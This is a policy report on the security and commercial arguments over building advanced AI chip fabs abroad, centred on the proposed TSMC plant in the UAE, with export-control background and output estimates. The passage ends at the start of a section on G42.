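# Building advanced AI chip plants in foreign countries: the security arguments and the cases

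## How AI chips are made, and who has a say over a plant abroad

AI accelerators are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Nearly all of the leading ones start out in the factories, or fabs, of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies have designed. In *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) estimate that Taiwan has more than 90% of TSMC's capacity and more than 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips.

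That concentration worries governments, because China claims Taiwan, and many of TSMC's facilities are less than 100 miles from the Chinese coast, according to NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan*. The United States, Japan and Germany have brought TSMC fabs to their own soil. Other states want them too, and a proposed complex in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has drawn the sharpest objections. Every plant abroad raises four questions: who gets the chips, who learns the process, who controls the site, and what happens when the host's political relations change. The answers depend on how chips are made and which governments' laws apply at each stage.

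### From design to finished accelerator

Nvidia dominates chip design, with roughly 70% of the AI chip market according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Its biggest customers, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, increasingly design custom chips for their particular workloads, and forecasters expect servers with such chips to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. This shift has changed little in manufacturing, because TSMC makes chips for all five as well as for Nvidia. TSMC sells its output to whichever designer ordered it, so hosting a plant doesn't by itself give a country a claim on the chips made there. The country has to negotiate for one, or its companies have to order chips like any other customer.

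Fabrication builds the designed circuits on a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. Engineers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project part of the circuit pattern onto it, etch the pattern in, and add other materials. They repeat these steps layer by layer for months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies these machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Each generation of the process is called a node and is named in nanometres (N4, N3, N2), with smaller numbers for newer nodes.

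Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks chip components, estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer sells for about $20,000. The wafer is cut into dies, pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit, and gives dozens of usable accelerator dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it largely decides whether a fab makes money. Yield is lower for large dies because one defect can ruin the whole die. Nvidia's are close to 800 square millimetres, about as large as the machines can print.

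TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of South Korea's Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 under a broader definition of the market, which includes chips that manufacturers such as Intel make for themselves. Both figures include many older chips that are not used for AI. For nodes of 5 nanometres and below, which the leading accelerators use, Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of world capacity at 85% to 95%.

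To become an accelerator, a finished die needs memory beside it that can deliver data as fast as the processor uses it. Manufacturers get that speed by stacking memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only three companies supply in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one unit. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, and virtually all high-end accelerators use it.

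A new wafer fab on its own would have added few AI accelerators in 2025, because chip designers were short of packaging and memory. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, the processor part, according to Epoch AI. In a later Epoch estimate, their share of packaging eased to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. Phones, PCs and networking gear used the rest of the logic, and the AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

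By the middle of 2026 wafers were short as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) had predicted this shortage because Nvidia's next accelerators move to the crowded 3-nanometre node, and TrendForce reports that orders filled TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines in the second quarter. The shortage strengthens the commercial argument for building more fabs somewhere, but a country that hosts one may still not get accelerators from it, since the dies may have to go to another country for packaging and the memory has to come from one of three firms.

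### Why a fab costs so much and takes so long

Equipment makes up about 80% of the initial cost of a fab, according to SemiAnalysis. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports an older estimate by the consultancy IBS that a 2-nanometre fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion. That is about $8 billion more than its 3-nanometre equivalent, mostly because it needs more EUV machines. Recent spending is similar. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chairman, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion for Arizona and said it would probably pay for "four or more" fabs, packaging plants included. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, compared with $101 billion for the previous three years combined.

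Spending more money can speed up a new fab only so much. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, the period in which engineers bring output and yield to a profitable level. The total is three to five years for a company that already has a working process and has built and ramped up many fabs. Developing a new node, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

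Chip plants can do worse abroad than at home. TSMC opened a plant in Washington State, WaferTech, in the 1990s, and its founder Morris Chang later admitted that the company had expected costs comparable to Taiwan's. Patel and colleagues report that operations took four years to settle, and that margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan. TSMC now has far more experience and pricing power. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, which it can afford with a gross margin of 67.7%.

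A finished fab also needs a constant flow of supplies. SemiAnalysis estimates that materials, chemicals, tool maintenance and energy make up more than 60% of running costs. In Taiwan most of the main suppliers have factories close by, and a senior TSMC executive has boasted that the company can get anything it needs within an hour. TSMC's Arizona fab still relies on suppliers and engineers in Asia. When an outage at an outside gas supplier sent impure gas into the fab in 2025, TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. The lithography machines also need around-the-clock support. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes its EUV support engineers in Chandler, Arizona, handing over problems from the night shift to the day shift.

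Taiwan is exposed to this too. During the Middle East crisis in the spring of 2026, TSMC told investors that prices of certain chemicals and gases would probably rise, but that it held safety stocks and bought helium and hydrogen from several regions. A host country with hardly any chip industry of its own depends even more on outside suppliers, and anyone who can cut off spare parts and service engineers can shut down its plant.

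### Whose law applies

The host country has the most obvious powers. Its officials grant the land, building permits, power and water, and the visas that let Taiwanese engineers work there, and its courts and police have jurisdiction over the buildings. It usually pays part of the cost and attaches conditions.

Taiwan has a say over TSMC's foreign plants because the company is Taiwanese. TSMC must get the economics ministry's approval before it makes a large investment abroad, and the ministry can refuse or set terms. The ministry also applies the N-2 rule, a policy of keeping the company's foreign plants two generations behind those at home. The government has a representative among TSMC's ten directors.

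American law reaches furthest, because it follows the technology wherever it goes. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover goods leaving the United States, so that an American etching machine may need a licence, meaning permission for a particular sale, before it goes to a fab overseas. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover goods that have never been near the United States. The rule has two parts:

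1. How the item was made. It qualifies if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which some major piece of equipment is itself such a product.
2. What the item is and where it is going. The rule has several versions, and each specifies a type of item, a group of destinations, a list of buyers or some combination of these.

Advanced chips almost always meet the first part, because every leading-edge fab uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and designers lay out their chips with American software. If a chip also meets the second part, the foundry needs an American licence to deliver it, even if the foundry is Taiwanese and the fab and the customer are in the same third country.

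The rule has real force. In May 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote it to cover chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and deliveries ended that September. In October 2022 BIS added a version for advanced AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that these controls pick out chips by performance thresholds and extend to chipmaking equipment. (The Dutch government has a separate veto over EUV machines and has never let ASML ship one to China.)

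The controls are weak on enforcement. As Ansari points out, they are based on the assumption that somebody can check who is using a chip after its sale and can spot diversion, which is when chips pass through third countries to a forbidden buyer. The controls provide no means of doing either. A fab abroad adds another place to monitor.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends heavily on the destination, and BIS sorts countries into Country Groups for this purpose. Group A:5 contains close partners. The D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns, such as missile proliferation, and D:5 is for those under an American arms embargo, including China. Exporters to favoured groups can often use a licence exception, which lets them ship without applying for each sale if they meet its conditions. These can be narrow: the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the UAE, which BIS moved into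 A:5 in July 2026, can receive AI chips without a licence only if the recipient is on a list of approved end users. BIS can change a country's group, or that list, by publishing a rule. A fab takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so its owner has to invest based on a guess about the host country's relations with Washington years later.

The regulations cover sharing technology as well as shipping goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, and release can mean showing someone a document, letting them inspect equipment or talking to them. If TSMC explains a controlled process step to an Emirati engineer on a work visa in Phoenix, American law treats this as an export to the Emirates, known as a "deemed export". Explaining American-controlled technology to a Chinese engineer at a plant in the Gulf would likewise count as a re-export to China.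 Whether either conversation needs a licence depends, as with goods, on the technology and the country.

These provisions are easier to apply to documents than to experience. A company can keep a list of who has opened a recipe file, but when an engineer with ten years on a production line changes jobs, it is much harder to say which parts of that experience count as controlled technology.

The US government also has leverage over TSMC through the subsidies it has awarded the company under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that pays companies to make chips in America. Patel and colleagues attribute American involvement in the 2025 talks about a fab in the UAE to the programme's guardrails rule, which restricts expansion in "foreign countries of concern". This is doubtful, since the phrase refers to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, not the UAE. Control over the American tools such a fab would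 need is a more likely source of leverage.

### Chips, know-how and the site

A country that hosts an advanced chip plant can gain finished chips, the know-how to make them, and power over the site, but one does not always come with the others. People who argue about foreign fabs often fail to separate these gains when they speak of a country "getting" advanced chipmaking.

The United Arab Emirates can fill data centres with AI chips even though it has no advanced fab and its engineers are not learning to run one. Under a May 2025 agreement with Washington, BIS has approved the government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers. Importing chips may be enough for a state that mainly wants computing power, and it is much quicker than building a fab.

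Taiwan itself once gained chipmaking know-how without hosting a foreign company's plant. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent young engineers to RCA's factories in the United States to learn it. RCA kept its factories and customers. The engineers brought the process home, and TSMC grew out of the institute in 1987.

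Running a foreign fab teaches people less than that arrangement did, or at least something different. TSMC starts volume production of its newest process in Taiwan, because production at that stage has to work closely with research. By the time its 4-nanometre process reached Arizona, engineers in Taiwan had been running it in volume for more than two years and had tuned its settings. Staff at the foreign plant learn to run a mature process and fix what goes wrong. Those skills are valuable to a competitor, but they do not include developing the next process.

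Arizona also shows that control over a site may achieve little by itself. The Phoenix fab is subject to American law, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. But the site had no advanced packaging line, so the dies had to go to Taiwan to be made into accelerators. These also needed high-bandwidth memory, and most of the world's supply came from South Korean companies. If the Taiwan Strait had closed that month, the United States would have had full legal authority over a working fab and a stock of dies, but it could not have turned the dies into finished AI chips in any quantity.

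## The proposed TSMC plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the arguments over it

Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the country's oil wealth, wanted a chip plant well before the AI boom. It planned one in 2010 through a foundry company it owned, and since 2024 it has tried to attract TSMC and Samsung. Nobody has built an advanced fab there yet.

### From GlobalFoundries to TSMC, 2010 to 2026

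The first plan for a chip plant in the UAE came from GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker that Abu Dhabi's state-owned Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC) had set up with the American chip designer AMD in 2009. In June 2010 GlobalFoundries and ATIC announced a site near Abu Dhabi's international airport for a plant that would start operating by 2015, according to The National's *Chip maker delays plan for factory in capital* (2011). MEED, a Middle East business publication, put the cost at $6 billion. ATIC owned 91% of GlobalFoundries by 2011, so it did not have to persuade a foreign company's board to build the plant.

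ATIC still postponed the project that year. Its chief executive, Ibrahim Ajami, said the board did not want another facility while the world economy was so volatile. Demand for personal computers was weak, and analysts thought the industry had plenty of capacity. MEED's sources also attributed the delay to Intel, which had put several of its own projects on hold and whose plant in Dalian, China, was supposed to use components from Abu Dhabi.

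The money went to New York State instead, where GlobalFoundries was finishing a fab that had already cost ATIC more than $4 billion. In January 2014 Ajami announced that Mubadala, the state investment fund that controls ATIC, would put another $9–10 billion into the New York site (Al Arabiya, *Abu Dhabi’s ATIC to invest up to $10bn in U.S. chip plant*, 2014). The Abu Dhabi fab was still on hold, and GlobalFoundries never built it. Although Abu Dhabi had the money, a site and control of a foundry company, it preferred to expand an existing fab.

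The Emirates have a small stake in the AI supply chain through Mubadala, which still owns part of GlobalFoundries. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries announced a $2 billion deal to supply TSMC with silicon interposers, the wiring layers used in advanced packaging. It will make them in the United States and begin large-scale production at the start of 2028, according to The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement* (2026).

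The idea of a plant in the Emirates came back on a much larger scale in September 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior TSMC executives had visited the country to discuss a complex on a par with the company's largest and most advanced in Taiwan, and that Samsung's leaders had made a similar trip. According to The Decoder's *TSMC and Samsung consider building $100B chip factories in UAE*, the early terms had the Emirates paying for the projects, with Mubadala in a central role, at a cost that could exceed $100 billion. American officials worried that AI chips would be shipped from the Emirates to China, so the companies discussed giving the United States oversight of both production and shipments. Taiwan News put the cost of a single state-of-the-art plant at up to $20 billion, so $100 billion would have paid for about five.

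TSMC responded the next day that it had no new foreign investments planned but was "always open to constructive discussion" (Taipei Times, 2024). Mubadala's spokesman said there were no detailed plans. Neither denied that the talks had taken place.

The talks resumed under Donald Trump. In the spring of 2025, TSMC met several times with Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and with MGX, an investment fund with ties to the Emirati ruling family, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Ahmed's TechSpot article, *TSMC is once again in talks with US officials*. The meetings were about a gigafab, a complex of six factories similar to the one TSMC is building in Arizona. The discussions were at an early stage, and progress depended on Washington's view of the security risks.

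TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, responded to the speculation on 3 June 2025, the day of the company's annual shareholders' meeting. He told reporters that TSMC had no plans for a fab in the Middle East because it had no customers there (Wu, 2025, *TSMC flags delays in Japan after ‘warm’ talks with Trump*). He gave shareholders the same answer and mentioned the Emirates by name, according to the Tribune's *TSMC has no plans to set up manufacturing plant in Middle East*.

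Wei's reason makes sense for a foundry. TSMC's customers are companies that design chips, and Emirati companies mostly buy finished accelerators from those designers. When a data centre in Abu Dhabi orders processors from Nvidia, Nvidia can have the dies made in Taiwan or Arizona. Demand for accelerators in the Emirates is growing, and the first 500 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi should start up before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). But that demand does not create customers for a foundry. Wei's reason is commercial, though, so it could lapse, and he did not promise that TSMC would stay out of the Gulf on security grounds.

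TSMC has since made large commitments elsewhere. In July 2026 it raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). It has also applied for a tax break on a possible campus in Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Wei told investors in October that TSMC had nearly 20 fabs in progress, 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. By early December it had not announced any in the Emirates.

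MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026) values all of the Gulf's semiconductor projects at $833 million, out of $1.68 trillion worldwide. Tom's Hardware estimates that a single 2-nanometre production module, with a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month, costs $25–35 billion, at least 30 times the value of all the Gulf projects combined.

### The case for a plant in the Gulf

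Supporters of the plant have argued for it mostly in private, and their reasons became public when people described the talks to reporters.

One reason for the plant is that the world needs more chips. The parties to the 2024 talks wanted to raise global production and lower prices without hurting chipmakers' profits, according to The Decoder. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly had a larger plan along the same lines, seeking trillions of dollars from Middle Eastern governments to build a network of AI chip factories. The shortage has worsened since then. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in December 2026, Wei joked that he had no more wafers to share with his customers, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, then joined him on stage and asked for more.

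Jimmy Goodrich, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, criticised Altman's idea in CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*. He argued that the whole supply chain has to grow together, so spending heavily on new factories does not quickly produce more AI chips. He also warned that building on that scale would draw engineers away from existing chipmakers and, if it succeeded, leave the industry with a glut.

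The glut looks unlikely now that TSMC has sold all it can make. Goodrich's point about the supply chain has held up better, because memory and packaging could still limit the output of accelerators from a new fab. Wei estimates that a fab takes three to five years to reach full production, so a plant agreed in early 2027 would reach it between 2030 and 2032. The Texas campus, which already has a proposed site and a budget, would not start commercial operations until 2031. An Emirati plant therefore could not ease the present shortage. It would add to supply in the 2030s only if TSMC built it in addition to its other projects, rather than in place of one of them.

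The Emirates can also offer land, energy and money. The country plans a 5-gigawatt computing campus, so it can presumably power a fab. Quick access to land matters too. TSMC put off building its second Japanese fab because its first had clogged the local roads, and in Japan buying the land to widen a road can take years or even decades. The Emirati government could probably clear a site and build the roads much faster.

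Gulf funding matters less than it appears to, because TSMC is profitable enough to build without it. A subsidy could make up for the higher costs of a remote site, but it would do less to solve the Emirates' shortages of water and engineers. The Emirates get most of their water from desalination, and Taiwan News reports that it would need significant further purification before a fab could rinse wafers with it. Fabs everywhere purify their water, so this adds to the cost without ruling a plant out. The lack of local engineers is a more serious problem. The chipmakers would have to bring staff from their home countries and elsewhere, and they need the same people for their other new plants.

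In *The Chip Insider®– TSMC's Arabian Flights*, the veteran chip industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson dismisses the sensible objections in the online debate about these obstacles as "old challenges that everyone knows" and points to the Gulf's real reasons to prepare for a future after oil. Those reasons explain why a host would accept years of losses, but they don't give TSMC a reason to do so.

A plant in the Gulf would also be out of range of a blockade of Taiwan. American officials make this argument for the plants in Arizona. At the December ceremony Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States had been making less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips it uses, and that the new plants would raise this to 40% and then 50%, "protecting us". Goodrich thinks the argument does not work for Abu Dhabi, and says that chip factories in the Middle East would do nothing to make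 American supply chains more resilient.

He is right that an Emirati plant would be much less useful to Washington than one in Arizona. The Gulf is dangerous too, as the 2026 war with Iran showed, and a fab there would rely on Taiwan for engineers and on Asian plants for packaging. But having two vulnerable suppliers is still better than having one, provided the same crisis doesn't stop both. If China blockaded Taiwan, an Emirati fab could keep working until its stocks of parts and chemicals ran out.

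In Taiwan, reducing the world's dependence on the island can count as a reason against building plants abroad. According to the theory of the silicon shield, the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips makes China hesitate to attack and gives other countries a reason to help defend the island. Each advanced plant overseas weakens that reliance a little. CSET's *Taiwan’s Flagship Chip Maker Charts a Future Beyond Taiwan* (2026), a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Wall Street Journal examined this challenge to the theory in January 2026, with particular attention to TSMC's growing American investments. An Emirati plant would also weaken the reliance on Taiwan, but unlike the Arizona plants, it would not bring Taiwan closer to the United States, the country most likely to defend it.

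Another argument is diplomatic, since chip deals may draw the Emirates away from China and towards the United States. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute in Washington, places the Trump administration's chip sales within a policy of "compute diplomacy" that took firm shape after the president's tour of the Gulf in May 2025. When news of the 2024 talks broke, a spokesperson for the Biden administration's National Security Council said that the partnership with the Emirates on advanced technology was moving in the right direction. A fab would go further than chip sales because it would tie the two countries together for as long as it ran.

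Alex Capri, who lectures at the National University of Singapore's business school, told CNBC he expected Washington to keep pressing the Emirates not to work with China because the plants would make advanced AI chips. The article also appeared on NBC Los Angeles as *TSMC and Samsung in talks with UAE to build chip megafactories*. A fab would give American officials a standing reason to press, but probably not more leverage, because leverage depends on having something left to withhold. Washington can approve chip exports in instalments and slow the next one if it is unhappy, but it can't hand over a working fab that way. In one such export approval, in November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

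Supporters can reply that the host would still receive what it needs in instalments, because a fab always needs foreign parts, chemicals and engineers. The companies' 2024 offer of American oversight relied on the same idea, that outsiders could run and monitor the plant while the host gained prestige and a share of the profits. If relations broke down, the suppliers could leave, and production would decline and then stop.

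This is the best argument for the plant, but it has two weaknesses. First, American inspectors would need Emirati visas and permission to enter the site, so oversight would be weakest during a dispute, when it mattered most. Second, the threat to withdraw support is too drastic for minor violations. Shutting down a large fab would hurt Nvidia, Apple or whoever else had ordered its wafers, probably more than it would hurt the Emirates. Washington might do that if China took over the site, but surely not if a few thousand dies went missing.

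### The case against

According to Ahmed, critics within the Trump administration argued in 2025 that the government can regulate AI data centres through licensing and oversight, but that a chip plant would build up local know-how and production that the United States could lose control over. They also pointed to Emirati ties with China.

American law would reach a TSMC fab in Abu Dhabi, because the company would have to follow the foreign direct product rule there just as it does in Taiwan.

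A plant in the UAE would change who could physically stop a shipment. An imported accelerator has a named recipient, and officials who doubt that recipient can keep the chip from leaving for the UAE. A die made in Abu Dhabi would already be there, so Washington would have to rely on TSMC's local managers and Emirati customs officers to notice if someone tried to sell it to a forbidden buyer. This weakness was behind American officials' worries in 2024 about shipments from Emirati plants to China. They also had reason for concern from outside the Gulf, since Huawei has obtained TSMC-made dies through an intermediary.

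The second fear is that people would learn the process and take it elsewhere. At the 2025 shareholders' meeting, Wei assured investors in general terms that TSMC's intellectual property would remain protected as the company expanded abroad, according to TVBS News' *TSMC head rejects American TSMC fears amid expansion push* (2025). There is some reason for confidence, because a modern process has hundreds of steps that depend on one another, and a thief who copied the settings for a few of them would still be far from a working production line. Taiwan's N-2 rule would also keep the newest process at home.

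The N-2 rule is less reassuring against China. A process two generations behind Taiwan's is still ahead of anything Chinese fabs can make in quantity, because ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Engineers who had learned to run EUV lines profitably in Abu Dhabi would be valuable to a Chinese company even if their process was old by TSMC's standards.

Because the UAE is short of local engineers, foreigners would fill most of the skilled jobs, and few Emiratis would learn much in the early years. But the plant would have to recruit from many countries, and those recruits would later go home or change employers, taking their knowledge with them. The American rules on sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals would apply to each of them. Enforcing those rules would be hard even in Phoenix, and in Abu Dhabi inspectors would also need the UAE's cooperation.

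A third argument is that the plant's owner would depend on good relations between the Emirates, the United States and Taiwan for many years. Chip plants last for decades, and TSMC still runs the one it opened in Washington State in the 1990s. They also take years to earn back their cost. At the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI gives for a 3-nanometre wafer, a module making 20,000 wafers a month would bring in $4.8 billion a year. Its sales would take roughly five to seven years to match a construction bill of $25–35 billion, before counting running costs such as staff and chemicals. Newer wafers sell for more, which would shorten the wait. Even so, construction and payback together would take around a decade.

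Goodrich doubts that the Gulf can offer this, and describes the region as authoritarian and "cozy with China and Russia". U.S. policy has also changed quickly. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to the Emirates, and the next administration moved the country into a group of close partners. BIS could reverse that move with a new rule, but a fab already built there would remain.

Emirati money doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. If Mubadala or MGX paid for most of the plant, TSMC would lose less if political relations broke down, but the fund would probably expect part ownership and some say over who ran the site. Goodrich argues more generally that sovereign investors in chips want more than a financial return.

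Finally, some officials in the Trump administration feared that a plant in the Gulf would take resources away from Arizona. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC quashes UAE fab rumors, but says AI demand remains fierce* (2025) also lists concerns about losing talent from other sites and about Chinese and Iranian influence in the region. The concern about money is weak because the Emirates were offering to pay, but the concern about workers is stronger. When TSMC had promised to invest $165 billion in its American expansion, Wei told Trump that finishing it within five years would be "very, very difficult" because skilled workers were so scarce. TSMC has since raised its promise to $265 billion.

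An experienced engineer cannot start up a fab in Phoenix and another in Abu Dhabi in the same month. TSMC can train more people, but the trainers would be the same experienced staff that Arizona needs. Of all the objections, the staffing objection depends least on guesses about Emirati politics, and it would apply equally to a plant in a country that everyone trusted.

### Is a fab riskier than a data centre?

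The critics' comparison between fabs and data centres can be quantified. Suppose an Emirati plant starts 20,000 wafers a month and makes only large dies for AI accelerators.

1. **Candidates per wafer.** A common approximation divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge: πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of the die. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the size of Nvidia's, this is 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65.
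2. **Working dies.** TSMC keeps its yields secret, but 60% is a plausible figure for such a large die, and gives 39 working dies per wafer.
3. **Accelerators per wafer.** Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use two dies each, so a wafer is enough for 19.5 of them.
4. **Accelerators per year.** At 240,000 wafers a year, the plant makes the dies for about 4.7 million accelerators.

The chip quota from May 2025 is a natural comparison for the proposed plant. Under a preliminary agreement with the United States, the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 of them going to G42, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). The agreement was to start in 2025 and might last until 2030. Fortune (2025) reported the same yearly number but said the deal would run to 2027, and put G42's total share at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia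 chip. The quota already alarmed some people in Washington, who thought that American hardware might end up in China.

On these assumptions the plant would make the dies for more than nine times the yearly quota. It would need 39 days to match the quota and less than three days to match the 35,000 chips that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025. One year of production would exceed everything that the Emirates could import under the agreement, even if it ran for six years. The result holds up against changes in most of the assumptions:

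| Change in the assumptions | Accelerators a year | Multiple of the 500,000 quota |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 million | 9.4 |
| Yield of 40% | 3.1 million | 6.2 |
| Four dies per accelerator | 2.3 million | 4.7 |
| 12% of wafers go to accelerators | 560,000 | 1.1 |
| Six plants of this size | 28 million | 56 |

Yield has little effect on the comparison, because it would have to drop to about 6% before the plant's output fell to the level of the quota, and no company would keep a fab running at that yield. The product mix matters far more. The 12% in the table is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of advanced logic dies that the four biggest designers of AI chips used in 2025. An Emirati fab with the same mix would make accelerator dies at about the rate of the import quota. However, the mix would depend on TSMC's customers and could change without any new construction.

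So the officials were right about scale. A data centre holds a fixed number of ageing chips that an inspector can count, but a fab makes more every day, so even a small percentage of its output can be a large number of chips. If 2% of this plant's dies went missing, they would be enough for about 94,000 accelerators a year, nearly as many as G42's yearly share of the quota.

Data centres compare less favourably with fabs on other points. Their chips are ready for use from the day they open, and a Chinese company could rent them remotely without moving any hardware. Goodrich was more concerned about Chinese access to powerful computers in the Gulf than about G42's investments in China. The licensing that made data centres look easy to control has also loosened since 2025, because approved recipients in the Emirates no longer need a licence for each shipment. A fab's software, by contrast,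 tracks every wafer through every step, so missing dies would show up if an honest person checked the records.

### What the estimate leaves out

The plant could supply dies for accelerators but none of the other parts, such as memory. A Blackwell accelerator carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 4.7 million accelerators would need about 37 million stacks a year. None of the three main suppliers makes this memory in the Gulf. All three could refuse to deliver, and because memory is already scarce, they could easily find other buyers.

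Packaging is an even firmer check, at least for now. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so dies from Abu Dhabi would presumably have to go to Taiwan, as those from Arizona do. The finished accelerators would then be in Taiwan, and importing any of them into the Emirates would require the same American permission as it does today.

The critics' claim about local production is therefore too strong if the Emirates has a fab but no packaging plant, though it would be more convincing if the country had both. According to MEED, the Gulf states are prioritizing chip design and assembly over fabrication. Assembly turns bare dies into finished chips. Ordinary assembly is much simpler than the advanced packaging that accelerators need, but a country would start with it. A government that approved a packaging plant in the Gulf because it seemed harmless would remove one of the main safeguards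 on any later fab.

Bare dies are a risk even without local packaging. They are small, a wafer holds dozens, and a Chinese buyer could have them packaged in China. The buyer would still have to find suitable memory, which American rules also restrict. Stolen dies are worth much less than stolen accelerators.

The fab would also need designs. A lithography machine prints from masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and each set of masks is made for one customer's chip. If the Emirates seized the plant, they could in principle keep printing the chips whose masks were on site until materials or spare parts ran out. To print anything else, they would need a new design fitted to TSMC's process, and new masks. Nvidia would not supply either, but a Chinese designer might well be willing to. A break between Abu Dhabi and Washington is therefore more dangerous if the Emirates also grow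 closer to Beijing. Even with a Chinese designer's help, a new design would take many months, and the fab would be losing its foreign engineers and suppliers in the meantime.

The estimate also counts the plant's output as the Emirates' own, though the chips would belong to the companies that ordered them, most of them American. Unless the Emirati government had negotiated a share, the plant would add little to the country's own supply of computing power.

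Wei's objection in June 2025 was a lack of customers in the region. As Goodrich notes, TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany have customers as co-investors. These companies have promised to use the plants as well as help pay for them. Mubadala and MGX can offer money but have no chips to order. If the Gulf's spending on chip design produces companies that need large numbers of advanced wafers, TSMC will need a different reason to refuse to build there.

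## The Emirates between China and the United States, 2019 to 2026

Anyone who builds a fab in Abu Dhabi is relying on Emirati foreign policy for at least a decade, and the past seven years give some idea of how risky that is. In 2019 the Emirates were building mobile networks with Huawei over American objections. By the summer of 2026 they had backed the United States in a war against Iran, and Washington had moved them into its most favoured export group. They moved towards the United States by bargaining, and American policy changed direction more than once in that time.

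### Huawei and the F-35

In 2019 the United States was pressing its partners to keep Huawei out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks because it feared that Beijing could use the equipment to spy. Etisalat, the larger of the Emirates' two state-controlled telecoms companies, nevertheless brought in Huawei to help build its 5G network, and its rival du used Huawei equipment too.

This became a problem for the Emirates' biggest arms purchase. In September 2020 they established diplomatic relations with Israel, and the Trump administration then agreed to sell them the F-35, a stealth fighter that no Arab state had bought. The package of up to 50 jets, 18 armed drones and munitions was worth about $23 billion. The two governments signed the deal on 20 January 2021, Trump's last day in office, and the Biden administration paused the sale to review it.

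American officials worried that Huawei equipment in the Emirati phone network could help China study the jet, whose value depends on keeping its radar signature secret. They wanted the equipment removed before the first jets were delivered, while the Emiratis wanted more time and an affordable replacement. In the same year, American intelligence agencies suspected that China was building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi, and construction stopped after American officials complained.

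In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the F-35 talks, citing technical requirements, limits on how they could use the jets, and cost. They could do without the F-35 because France was willing to sell them another good fighter, and they ordered 80 Rafales that month. American pressure had stopped construction at the port but had not removed Huawei from the phone network.

### G42 and the choice between suppliers

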